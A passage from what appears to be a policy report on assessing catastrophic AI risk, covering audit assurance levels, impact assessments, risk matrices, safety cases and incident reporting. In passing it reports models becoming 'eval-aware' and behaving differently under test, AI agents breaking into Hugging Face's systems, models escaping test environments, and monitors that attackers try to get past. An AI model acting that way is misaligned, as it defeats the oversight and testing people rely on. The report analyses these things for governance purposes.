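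- **Detecting manipulation.** They had to tell whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or its answer to a different input. Seeing inside the model was decisive.
- **Detecting lies.** They judged whether replies from four large language models were lies. Seeing one internal layer was crucial, and more questions and computing power helped modestly.

None of these tasks involved searching for dangerous capabilities, and two used models far simpler than any frontier model. But the results suggest that access rules designed for bias audits would be too narrow for an auditor who has to consider whether a model or its developer is being deceptive.

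### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors examine a frontier company as a whole. An audit of one model can be correct and still misleading. The company's public chatbot may be well protected while the company uses a riskier model internally, or while thieves could easily steal the model's weights. A small change, such as giving the model a new tool, can also make an audit result outdated.

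They define four AI Assurance Levels, AAL-1 to AAL-4, which tell readers how far they can trust an audit's conclusions.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the auditor could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Abilities that are hard to draw out, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
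| AAL-2 | Months or longer | Some of the models' internal workings, test records, past incidents, release decisions, staff in several departments | Problems in areas outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models in full, training data, computing records, internal messages about safety | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
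| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of the above, with tamper-evident records, hardware tests and inspections at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, auditors largely trust what the company tells them. At AAL-2, they rely mostly on direct evidence, for example by repeating some of the company's tests. AAL-4 should satisfy even someone who expects the company to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think it might one day be needed to verify a safety agreement between the United States and China.

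They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. One of the few examples they gave was a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, carried out by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls the scope proposed for AAL-2 and above the most expansive in the literature.

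The proposal does well on most of the four tests in this report's first section. It applies to the developer, allows audits before release and includes deliberate searches for severe dangers. It is weakest on consequences, because companies can still decline an audit or ignore bad results unless a law, an insurer or an important customer gives them a reason not to. Several authors work for organisations that assess AI systems, so they have an interest in the market growing. This is a reason to want outside evidence that the audits are worth their cost, though it doesn't make the proposal wrong.

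### Harms that one audit could cover

The proposed audits would cover four categories of risk, most of which include both present harms and possible catastrophes. Intentional misuse ranges from fraud and fake intimate images to biological weapons. Unintended behaviour ranges from an AI system deleting important files to loss of control. Information security covers the theft of users' data and of models. The fourth category, emergent social phenomena, includes emotional dependence on chatbots and encouragement of self-harm.

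The same audit work can help find both present harms and catastrophic dangers. An auditor who examines how a company detects and bans abusive users will learn something about its defences against both fraudsters and people who want help with a weapon. Weak control over who can copy sensitive files endangers both customers' conversations and the model's weights. The overlap is smaller for self-harm. The auditor could use similar methods to test whether safeguards hold up in long conversations, but would need psychologists instead of weapons experts.

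Brundage and colleagues compared their categories with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database. The categories covered every incident except those that didn't involve frontier AI, such as incidents with Waymo's self-driving cars, and those that didn't cause very significant harm, such as invented citations in a book about machine learning.

This shows that the audits would be relevant to many present harms, but not that they would prevent them. The categories are broad, and an incident counts as "covered" if it fits any of them. Past incidents also can't show whether the categories would include a new kind of catastrophe.

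Hiring bias depends on who applies and how an employer uses the scores, so it largely falls outside the proposal, which does not cover companies that only use someone else's model. A hiring tool could reject too many women even if the developer of its underlying model had passed the strictest audit. The proposal also isn't designed to address economic transformation or the gradual loss of human skills, so it would do little about the accumulative risks that Kasirzadeh describes.

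### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Most outside auditors of algorithms are paid by the company they examine, according to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026). The paper places them in the middle of its scale of independence, above companies that review themselves or use a second team under the same management, and below auditors who are appointed and paid by someone other than the company and have an enforceable right of access.

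An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Enron and Wirecard collapsed in accounting scandals despite having professional auditors. New York requires bias auditors to have no financial stake in the employer, but the employer still chooses and pays them. Gerchick and colleagues describe one auditor who declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool.

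Brundage and colleagues accept that this is a serious problem. They would ban fees that depend on the audit's result, require auditors to disclose financial ties, and impose a waiting period on people who move between auditors and AI companies. They would also limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client. In other fields the limit is typically 10% or 15%, but a specialist auditor might be unable to meet it because there are so few frontier developers. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists other proposals, including pooled funding, rotating auditors from a regulator's list, and a legal right to publish critical findings.

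These measures would make auditors less dependent on the companies, but a company that wants a lenient auditor is unlikely to adopt them voluntarily. Changing who pays also doesn't guarantee auditors access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues report that the outside investigators could examine only seven questions agreed in advance.

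Some companies also have an internal audit team that is partly independent of the teams building the products. Internal auditors can see confidential material without negotiating for it, and they can follow a project for years. But they work for the company, and Brundage and colleagues don't think the auditors' word alone should reassure outsiders. They could be more useful for producing records that external auditors can check. Often, though, there is no external auditor. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of how AI is integrated into larger systems, found that most had no external auditor.

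### What counts as passing?

AI Now's complaint that bias audits lack an agreed standard applies even more strongly to frontier models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has produced detailed, universally accepted criteria. Laws generally require companies to have safety policies but specify little about how strict those policies must be. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sometimes calls for external assessors, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds little consensus on what they should assess or what should happen afterwards.

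AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, sets minimum conditions for their independence, access and transparency. It does not require access to the development process, the underlying code or the people who built the system, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. An evaluator could therefore meet the standard without learning how the company decided that a model was safe to release.

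Auditors can still do useful work without an agreed standard, because they can check a company's own claims. If a company states that it tested a model for biological risks and that a committee approved the release, an auditor can repeat the tests and read the committee's records. But a company that promises very little can easily pass this kind of audit.

More precise rules would only partly solve this. New York has an exact formula but has never decided which results are acceptable. And once companies pass or fail based on a number, they have a reason to improve the number instead of the underlying safety. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body, like the one for American financial auditors, that could update the standards and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. But someone would still have to decide how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable, which is a political decision that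 auditors can't make for everyone else.

Even a good standard would not make test results fully reliable, because models are becoming what Goyal and colleagues call "eval-aware", or able to tell a test from real use. Company records and monitoring after release therefore matter more, since neither depends entirely on how a model behaves during a test. Bias auditors who use historical data largely avoid this problem because they examine decisions the tool has already made about real people.

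## Can impact assessments handle unlikely disasters?

The writer of an impact assessment has to predict what an AI system will do and whom it might hurt, whereas an auditor examines what the system already does. American officials have made such predictions about dams, roads and power stations since 1970, and several governments now require them for software. Predicting the effects of a program with one job is manageable. Predicting unlikely but enormous disasters is much harder, and some common ways of scoring risk understate their importance.

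### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use software to make, or help make, decisions about people's rights or benefits. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a department answers 65 questions about risk and 41 about what it has done to reduce that risk. It answers them at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes live, then publishes the results.

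The risk questions are worth up to 169 points. Up to 55 come from questions about data, up to 52 from questions about the impact on people and the environment, and up to 62 from questions about the project, the system, the algorithm and the type of decision. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system falls into.

The level determines the department's duties. The table lists the main ones from the 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. Amendments in June 2025 strengthened testing, transparency and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

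| Level | Score | Typical effects | Expert review | Final decision | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Reversible and brief | None | Software allowed | None |
| II | 26–50% | Probably reversible, short-term | At least one expert, or a journal article | Software allowed | None |
| III | 51–75% | Hard to reverse, ongoing | At least one expert, or a journal article | Human only | Head of the department |
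| IV | 76–100% | Irreversible and permanent | At least two experts, or a journal article | Human only | Treasury Board |

Good mitigation can lower a system's level. A department that earns at least 80% of the 77 mitigation points deducts 15% from its risk score. A system with 98 risk points, or 58% of the maximum, would normally be in Level III. After the deduction, it has about 83 points, or 49%, and moves to Level II, where software can make the final decision.

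Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which used an earlier version of the questionnaire, covers a program that sorts employment insurance claims. Officials have to recalculate a person's benefit when new information arrives, which happens about 300,000 times a year. The program predicts whether a recalculation would raise, lower or not change the benefit, so that the department can close the claims where nothing would change.

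The program scored 30 points. Questions about data accounted for 18 of them, including four for using personal information and four for combining several data sources. The program got only one point for each of five answers that it would have little or no impact on people's rights, equality, health or finances, or on the environment. Its score put it at Level I, so the department did not have to get an expert review, notify claimants or seek special approval.

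The department described the worst case as missing a claim that deserved a higher benefit, which is the worst case for one claimant rather than for the whole program. It also reported that the program identifies unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. If this means that one in ten of the claims it closes should have changed, closing 100,000 claims would leave 10,000 people with the wrong benefit. Officials check a random sample of closed claims, which should catch some of the errors.

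Some of the answers look careless. The department used the same paragraph about reducing its backlog to explain why the effects would be brief and reversible and why the program would hardly affect people's rights or equality. It also said both that the program connects to other IT systems and that it works in a closed system with no such connections. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* points out that the process relies on self-assessment. At Level I, no outside expert has to check for such mistakes.

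These weaknesses may be tolerable when officials can correct a wrong benefit decision later, but the scoring would cause more trouble if a catastrophe were possible. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer, so a system looks safer when they know less about it. And because the points are added together, a terrible answer to one question has little effect on the total. A system with the worst possible answers to all 20 impact questions and no points elsewhere would score 52, or 31% of the maximum, which would put it in Level II.

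### Two European assessments

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has required a similar exercise since 2018. Under Article 35 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), an organisation must assess any use of personal data that is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights, such as large-scale monitoring of a public place. The organisation must describe what it will do with the data and why, judge whether this is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to the people concerned, and set out safeguards. If the risk would still be high, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

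Article 27 of the EU AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which covers other rights too, such as equal treatment. It applies to public bodies and private providers of public services that use certain high-risk systems, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires them to describe:

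- how they will use the system, for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect, and what specific harms those people face;
- how humans will oversee it;
- what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

Deployers covered by Article 27 of the EU AI Act must send the results of their assessments to a regulator, but they do not have to wait for its approval. The duty starts on 2 December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how it works in practice. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invites comments on a draft form until 15 January 2027.

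The AI Act's impact assessment overlaps with the GDPR's, and the Act lets an organisation reuse parts of its GDPR assessment. *AI Omnibus*, by the European civil-society group ECNL, warns against letting the GDPR assessment replace the AI Act's, because organisations don't publish it and in practice it doesn't cover fundamental rights comprehensively.

*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026) offers a method for EU-funded research that avoids one weakness of the Canadian scoring. Assessors rate the risk to each right separately, from low to very high, and never combine the ratings into a total, according to *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026). A very high risk to life therefore stays visible even if the risks to twenty other rights are low. The method is advice, not official EU guidance.

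### Known uses and known victims

The Canadian, GDPR and Article 27 assessments all assume the assessor knows what a system is for, whom it will affect and what could go wrong. A bank that uses AI to score loan applications knows this reasonably well. It can list the groups of applicants, compare their rejection rates and set up an appeals process.

The developer of a frontier model can't foresee every use or list the people a misuse might hurt. If the model helped someone start a pandemic, the victims could be anyone, including people who had never heard of the model, and a complaints process would be of little use to them.

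The Canadian secretariat accepts that departments can't fully anticipate risks during development, so it wants them to review their assessments regularly. These reviews work when early mistakes are small enough to learn from, but they don't help if the first serious mistake is the disaster.

The rules also exclude some of the systems most relevant to catastrophic risk. Canada's directive doesn't apply to systems in test environments, although a model can be dangerous before its release. Article 27 of the AI Act exempts AI used in critical infrastructure, such as the safety components of electricity and water supplies. Other parts of the Act cover those systems, but the exemption suggests legislators designed this assessment to address unfair treatment of individuals, not mass-casualty accidents.

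The basic idea could still be useful. Chin lists algorithmic impact assessments among the measures for risks that spill over onto people outside the activity that causes them, and most catastrophes would do this. But the assessor would need to start from what a model can do instead of what its developer wants it to do, and estimate how much damage a hostile user, or the model itself, could cause with those abilities. Developers' published safety frameworks already take roughly this approach.

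### How a risk matrix gets the order wrong

An assessor who has identified a possible catastrophe still has to decide how much attention it deserves. Many organisations use a risk matrix. They score each harm from 1 to 5 for both likelihood and severity, multiply the two scores, and deal first with the harms with the highest products.

The matrix can put a minor risk ahead of a much larger one, as in this example:

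| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance each year | 50% | 0.1% |
| Size of loss | $10 million | $100 billion |
| Expected loss each year | $5 million | $100 million |
| Likelihood score | 4 | 1 |
| Severity score | 2 | 5 |
| Matrix result | 8 | 5 |

Expected loss is probability multiplied by the size of the loss. B's expected loss is 20 times A's, yet the matrix ranks A first.

This happens because the scores compress huge differences into a few steps. B's loss is 10,000 times as large as A's, but its severity score is only 2.5 times as high. A is 500 times as likely as B, and its likelihood score is four times as high. The matrix therefore shrinks the difference in severity much more than the difference in likelihood. The top severity category also has no upper limit, so B would still score 5 if its loss were $100 trillion.

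The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can be "worse than useless" when frequent harms tend to be mild and rare ones severe. AI risks often fit that pattern, since biased decisions are common and a mass-casualty attack would be rare. Adding the likelihood and severity scores instead of multiplying them would not be enough, because biased decisions (5 + 1) and a mass-casualty attack (1 + 5) would both get 6. The scores would also need to rise by one for every tenfold increase in likelihood or loss, with no cap at 5.

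A simpler fix is a severity override, which gives top priority to any harm with the highest severity score, however unlikely. The override would put B first. But it would give the same priority to a $100 billion loss with a one-in-a-billion chance of happening each year, even though the expected loss is only $100 a year. Almost anyone can imagine a catastrophe, so an override needs a plausibility test.

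A probabilistic assessment would use the estimates themselves and state how uncertain they are. B has a higher expected loss than A if its yearly chance is above 0.005%, or 1 in 20,000. The company therefore needs to know only whether the chance is likely to be above that, not whether it is 0.1% or 0.5%. The estimates also show what precautions are worth. Halving the chance of B would save an average of $50 million a year, ten times as much as eliminating A.

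B is even more important than its expected loss suggests, because a company might survive several $10 million losses but not one of $100 billion, and nobody can reverse a large number of deaths.

### Worst cases in environmental law

The question of which unlikely disasters deserve analysis has already come up in American environmental law. Since 1970 the National Environmental Policy Act has required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major projects before approving them.

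In 1978 the White House Council on Environmental Quality, which oversaw this process, issued a rule for cases where an agency couldn't reasonably obtain important information. If the agency wanted to go ahead, it had to analyse the worst case and indicate how probable it was. In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), a federal appeals court applied this rule to a plan to bring supertankers into Galveston Bay in Texas, and required an analysis of what would happen if a tanker lost its entire cargo there.

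Critics of the rule complained that an agency could always imagine something worse and that the results were often speculative. In 1986 the council replaced it with a rule that required agencies to state what information was missing, summarise the credible scientific evidence, and evaluate the possible effects with generally accepted methods. Agencies had to include catastrophic effects "even if their probability of occurrence is low", but only if the analysis had credible scientific support and wasn't pure conjecture. The new rule works like a severity override with a plausibility test.

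The Supreme Court accepted the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). It rejected the argument by opponents of a ski resort in Washington State that the Forest Service still needed to analyse the worst case for a herd of mule deer. It also held that the act requires an agency to make an informed decision, but not to decide wisely or prevent the harms it describes.

*San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) is closer to the problem of AI misuse. A local group wanted the commission to consider the risk of a terrorist attack on a planned storage site for used nuclear fuel at the Diablo Canyon power plant in California. The commission refused, partly because nobody could calculate the probability of an attack. The federal appeals court for the western states rejected this reason, noting that the commission could still study how attackers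 might strike, where the site was vulnerable and how much radiation might escape. The government was also spending heavily to protect nuclear sites from terrorists, which made it hard to argue that the danger was too remote to consider.

But the victory had limited effects. Commission staff wrote a supplementary assessment that found no significant impact, and the same court upheld the outcome in 2011. In 2009, another appeals court had disagreed with the 2006 ruling in a case about a New Jersey reactor.

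The 1986 rule is no longer in force. In February 2025 the council announced that it was withdrawing all its regulations under the act, effective that April. The act still requires agencies to consider "reasonably foreseeable" effects, but no government-wide rule now specifies that these include unlikely catastrophes, and agencies follow their own procedures. In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer more to agencies' choices about what to study, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*.

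An AI law could borrow the 1986 wording. A developer would then have to analyse the risk of a biological attack even if it thought an attack unlikely, because experts can test whether a model gives useful help. Loss of control would be more contentious, since a developer could dismiss much of the evidence as conjecture. After *Robertson*, a legislature that wants developers to reduce a risk as well as describe it has good reason to require the reduction explicitly.

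### Estimating the chances

Probabilistic risk assessment, which engineers use for nuclear plants and spacecraft, breaks a disaster into steps and estimates the chance of each. For example, suppose that 1,000 people a year try to use an AI model to attack a power grid. If 1% of them get past the model's safeguards, 1% of those break into the grid's controls, and operators fail to stop 10% of the break-ins, we would expect 0.01 successful attacks a year, or one a century. The method also helps to compare precautions. If operators failed to stop 1% of the break-ins instead of 10%, the risk would fall tenfold.

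The calculation can go badly wrong if the steps are related. People skilled enough to defeat the safeguards are probably also better than average at breaking into power grids. If half of them got in instead of 1%, we would expect a successful attack every two years.

Researchers have begun to adapt the method to AI. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto et al., 2025) has assessors trace how a model's abilities, knowledge and means of acting could each lead to harm, then estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm. The nonprofit SaferAI has built similar risk models of AI-assisted cyberattacks and uses experts' estimates where data are missing. But Chin observes that people who model AI risks generally put less emphasis on numbers than those in fields such as finance. Chin's own model of a biological attack, for example, sets out the steps without calculating the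 total risk.

This caution is understandable, because there is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) examines the first version of Anthropic's policy for developing more capable models. The policy sorted models into safety levels, which Kasirzadeh treats as an indirect measure of risk. Nobody can observe that risk, so the company had to infer it from test results and similar evidence. It had not rigorously justified its thresholds for a catastrophe, and several models could together exceed a threshold even if each was below it.

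Experience with other technologies gives some support to both sides. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 flights, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. The managers' estimate was far too low to be useful, but engineers who knew the shuttle well were able to make a reasonable one.

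A risk analysis can be useful even if its estimate is poor. The American government's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated the risk of nuclear accidents. Reviewers concluded in 1978 that they couldn't tell whether its estimate of the probability of a meltdown was too high or too low, and that the study greatly understated the uncertainty. But it had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important causes of meltdowns, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979.

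Catastrophic risk is harder to estimate for AI than for nuclear reactors. Engineers have failure records for reactor pumps and valves, but AI risk also depends on attackers who look for ways around safeguards, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. A single precise probability for an AI catastrophe would therefore deserve little trust. But a company that releases a model without estimating the risk has still, in effect, decided that the risk is low enough. A rough range would at least let other people challenge that decision.

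### Making the developer prove it

Kasirzadeh suggests applying the precautionary principle to the most capable models. If scientists don't agree that a model is safe, its developer would have to show that it is. The developer could do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil and gas platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, which killed 167 people.

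A safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments that an AI developer could use. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent it from causing one, that it is trustworthy enough to behave well even without those controls, or, in the future, that a reliable AI adviser judges it to be safe.

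The argument from inability is the simplest, but it weakens as models improve. A developer whose model can find serious flaws in software might have to rely on controls instead. The developer could claim that the model has no internet access, that a monitor would detect an attempted attack, and that staff could shut the model down in time. Each claim would need evidence, such as trials in which a hostile team tries to get past the monitor. A critic could look for the weakest claim, which is hard to do with a total score of 30 out of 169.

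Safety cases still depend on judgments about probability. A claim that the monitor would detect almost every attack is an estimate, even without a number. But the developer has to explain why it believes the estimate, and missing evidence weakens its case. In Canada's questionnaire, by contrast, an unknown answer gets the lowest score. AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends that the government require safety cases for advanced AI in federal institutions and add scenario planning, with safeguards comparable to those in nuclear power and aviation. The government's summary of its 2025 amendments mentions neither safety cases nor scenario planning.

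A safety case can also become a paperwork exercise. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Engineers had recently completed a safety case for the fleet. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and that careful work could have revealed the danger. AI developers would also be tempted to assume their systems are safe, and would face commercial pressure to release them. In Britain, a company can't operate an offshore platform until the regulator has accepted its safety case. An AI regulator would need the same power, and enough expertise to recognise a bad argument.

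## Do reports of small AI failures warn of large ones?

Incident reporting starts from failures that have already happened, so it can reveal harms that an impact assessment would miss because nobody foresaw them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) argues that even perfectly designed safety policies won't prevent every serious harm, so regulators need to learn what goes wrong in practice.

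Anyone who uses these reports to prevent catastrophes must also assume that small failures and disasters share causes, such as poor training, a faulty part or a habit of ignoring alarms. Small failures are much more common, so they expose these causes sooner. A company that counts small failures and finds and fixes their causes should therefore prevent disasters too. Safety specialists have argued about this assumption for almost a century, and it holds for some small failures but not others.

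### Heinrich's triangle

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, popularised the inference in a 1931 book. He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers often draw this as a triangle with the major injury at the top. *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle* reports that Britain's railways, German industry and Australian mines analyse near misses or accidents without serious consequences.

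*Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* reports that the ratio came from 550,000 accidents, of which 1,666 caused death or major injury and 48,334 caused minor injuries. The study also shows how easily people can misuse the ratio. From one recorded explosion at a Chinese foundry, it infers 29 accidents with minor injuries and 300 with none, and calculates a yearly rate of 1.25 explosions per 1,000 foundries. Counting only the recorded explosion would give a rate 330 times lower.

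Heinrich's original records are lost, so nobody can check them. The safety consultant Fred Manuele, a prominent critic of Heinrich, also pointed out that American workers' compensation claims under $2,000 fell by 34% between 1999 and 2003, while those over $50,000 fell by only 7%. If minor and serious accidents had the same causes, both kinds of claim should have fallen by similar amounts.

Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore (2018) tested the triangle on 13 years of records from more than 25,000 American mining establishments. Sites with more of the less serious injuries were more likely to have a death, although the strength of the link depended on which injuries they counted and over how long. This supports a weaker version of Heinrich's idea, in which minor injuries help predict fatal ones but the ratio between them isn't fixed.

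Most deaths in American mines involve one worker at a time, for instance in a vehicle accident. The explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia, which killed 29 miners in 2010, involved methane and coal dust. Both can build up in a mine without causing the minor injuries that might warn of a disaster.

### What BP counted at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, explosions at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people, injured another 180 and caused losses of more than $1.5 billion. The accident was close in scale to SB 53's threshold for catastrophe.

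After a two-year investigation, the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) found that workers restarting part of the refinery had pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without draining any. A gauge showed the level falling when it was rising, and a high-level alarm did not go off. The 170-foot tower overflowed, and liquid shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it safely. The liquid formed a cloud of vapour, which an idling pickup truck probably ignited. All the dead were contractors working in or near temporary trailers.

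In July 2004, managers at BP's refinery told a visiting executive that its injury rate was the "best ever". Senior executives considered intervening further but didn't, because injury rates had improved. Meanwhile, leaks and other unplanned releases rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), known as the Baker Panel, explained how both trends could be true. Personal safety covers slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker. Process safety covers leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and faulty equipment, which can kill many people at once. Stricter seat belt rules can lower the injury rate without fixing a broken gauge. The panel found that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as evidence of acceptable process safety at its American refineries.

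The refinery had also had warnings of the right kind. The same stack had had eight earlier serious releases, and most startups had led to high liquid levels in the tower. According to the CSB, neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated them. The federal workplace safety regulator also concentrated on sites with high injury rates and gave less attention to rare disasters. An AI regulator that chose which companies to inspect by counting consumer complaints could make the same mistake.

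### Near misses in aviation

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. When a controller cleared the crew for the approach, they misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

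The Federal Aviation Administration then set up a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, controllers and mechanics describe what nearly went wrong, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. NASA has no power to fine anyone or suspend a licence, so pilots have less reason to hide their mistakes from it.

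The system has received more than two million reports. NASA warns against using them to calculate how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. The reports are more useful for showing how a problem occurs, which is what TWA's pilots needed to know. Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, though better aircraft, navigation and training also contributed.

Near-miss data do not help if nobody acts on them. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a passenger jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found records of 15,214 close encounters between helicopters and airliners there since October 2021. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The Federal Aviation Administration had the data but closed the helicopter route only after the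 collision.

### Is the small failure on the path to the large one?

A small failure warns of a disaster if it could lead to that disaster when the remaining safeguards also fail. The high liquid levels at Texas City warned of the explosion in this way, and the United crew's mistake warned of the TWA crash. A refinery worker's fall from a ladder did not warn of either disaster.

The same distinction applies to AI. A hiring program that rejects too many women is not a plausible step toward a biological attack, so even 10,000 reports of biased hiring would not warn of one. When a model breaks out of a test environment, that is a step toward a loss of control even if the model does little damage, which is why the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face matters so much.

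Many AI failures fall between these extremes because the same safeguard protects against both small and large harms. Suppose a chatbot at first refuses to discuss methods of self-harm but provides them after several hours of conversation. If the same weakness affects its refusals to help with weapons, the failure is an important warning. But a report that mentions only the self-harm would not show the connection. To help prevent catastrophes, an incident report has to record which safeguard failed and how, as well as who was hurt.

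Some disasters may produce few visible warnings. A person who tries and fails to make a virus with an AI model's help has no reason to report it. A developer may find such attempts in its own records, but not if the person has downloaded the model and runs it privately.

### What the numbers can show

Even after 1,000 runs without a disaster, the disaster rate could still be about 0.3% per run. If each run independently has a probability *p* of causing a disaster, the probability of *n* safe runs in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 1,000 runs at a 0.3% disaster rate, this is 0.997^1,000, or about 5%, the usual cut-off for calling a result surprising.

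The shortcut for this calculation, which statisticians call the rule of three, is to divide 3 by the number of safe runs. A developer would need three million safe runs to bring the limit down to one in a million. If people then used the model a million times a day, the limit would still allow an average of one disaster a day. The rule also assumes that future runs will be like past ones, which stops being true when a new attacker arrives or the developer gives the model a new tool.

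Near misses can reveal more about risk than a company's record of disasters. Suppose a company has 50 near misses a year, and each has a 1-in-1,000 chance of escalating into a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.999^50, or about 5%. Even at that risk, the company has about a 61% chance of going ten years without a disaster. After ten such years, its managers could easily conclude that the company was safe, despite the risk shown by its near misses.

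The result depends heavily on the chance of escalation. At 1 in 100, the yearly risk would be about 39%, and at 1 in 100,000 it would be 0.05%. Engineers can sometimes estimate this chance by studying the safeguards that were still in place, but nobody has reliable figures for frontier models. A failure that isn't on the causal path to a larger one has no chance of escalating, however often it happens.

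A company can still reduce the risk without knowing the exact chance. If a repair prevents half the near misses, and the rest are no more likely to escalate, the risk falls by roughly half. But fewer reports don't always mean fewer near misses. A 2005 planning document at Texas City listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk. If managers reward staff for low numbers, staff may leave incidents unreported.

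### What AI incident databases contain

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main public collections of AI failures. The AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms and near harms. The AIAAIC Repository also includes events that could have caused harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines an incident as an event that led to actual harm, but its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor also records potential dangers.

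All three databases depend heavily on news coverage, though the first two also accept reports from the public. A near miss inside an AI company has no victim and often no outside witness, so journalists rarely hear about it. The databases therefore probably contain many events like BP's injuries and few like its high liquid levels.

Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) report in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* that the OECD monitor contains about 2,700 records for 2024, about 4,600 for 2025 and more than 4,600 for the first eight months of 2026. They caution that incidents may not have increased at the same rate, because media coverage and collection methods also affect the number of records.

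Raw counts of AI incidents can be misleading. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched the OECD monitor for American cases in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and found 77 records for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, only three individual cases remained. News-based databases also overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent slow or widespread harms.

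### Adjusting for how much people use AI

A rising count of AI incidents can mean that people report more of them, that people use AI more, or that each use has become more dangerous. Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm separately from exposure (the number of opportunities for the harm to occur). Their main example is conversations in which American users sought support from chatbots about suicidal thoughts or self-harm.

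| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

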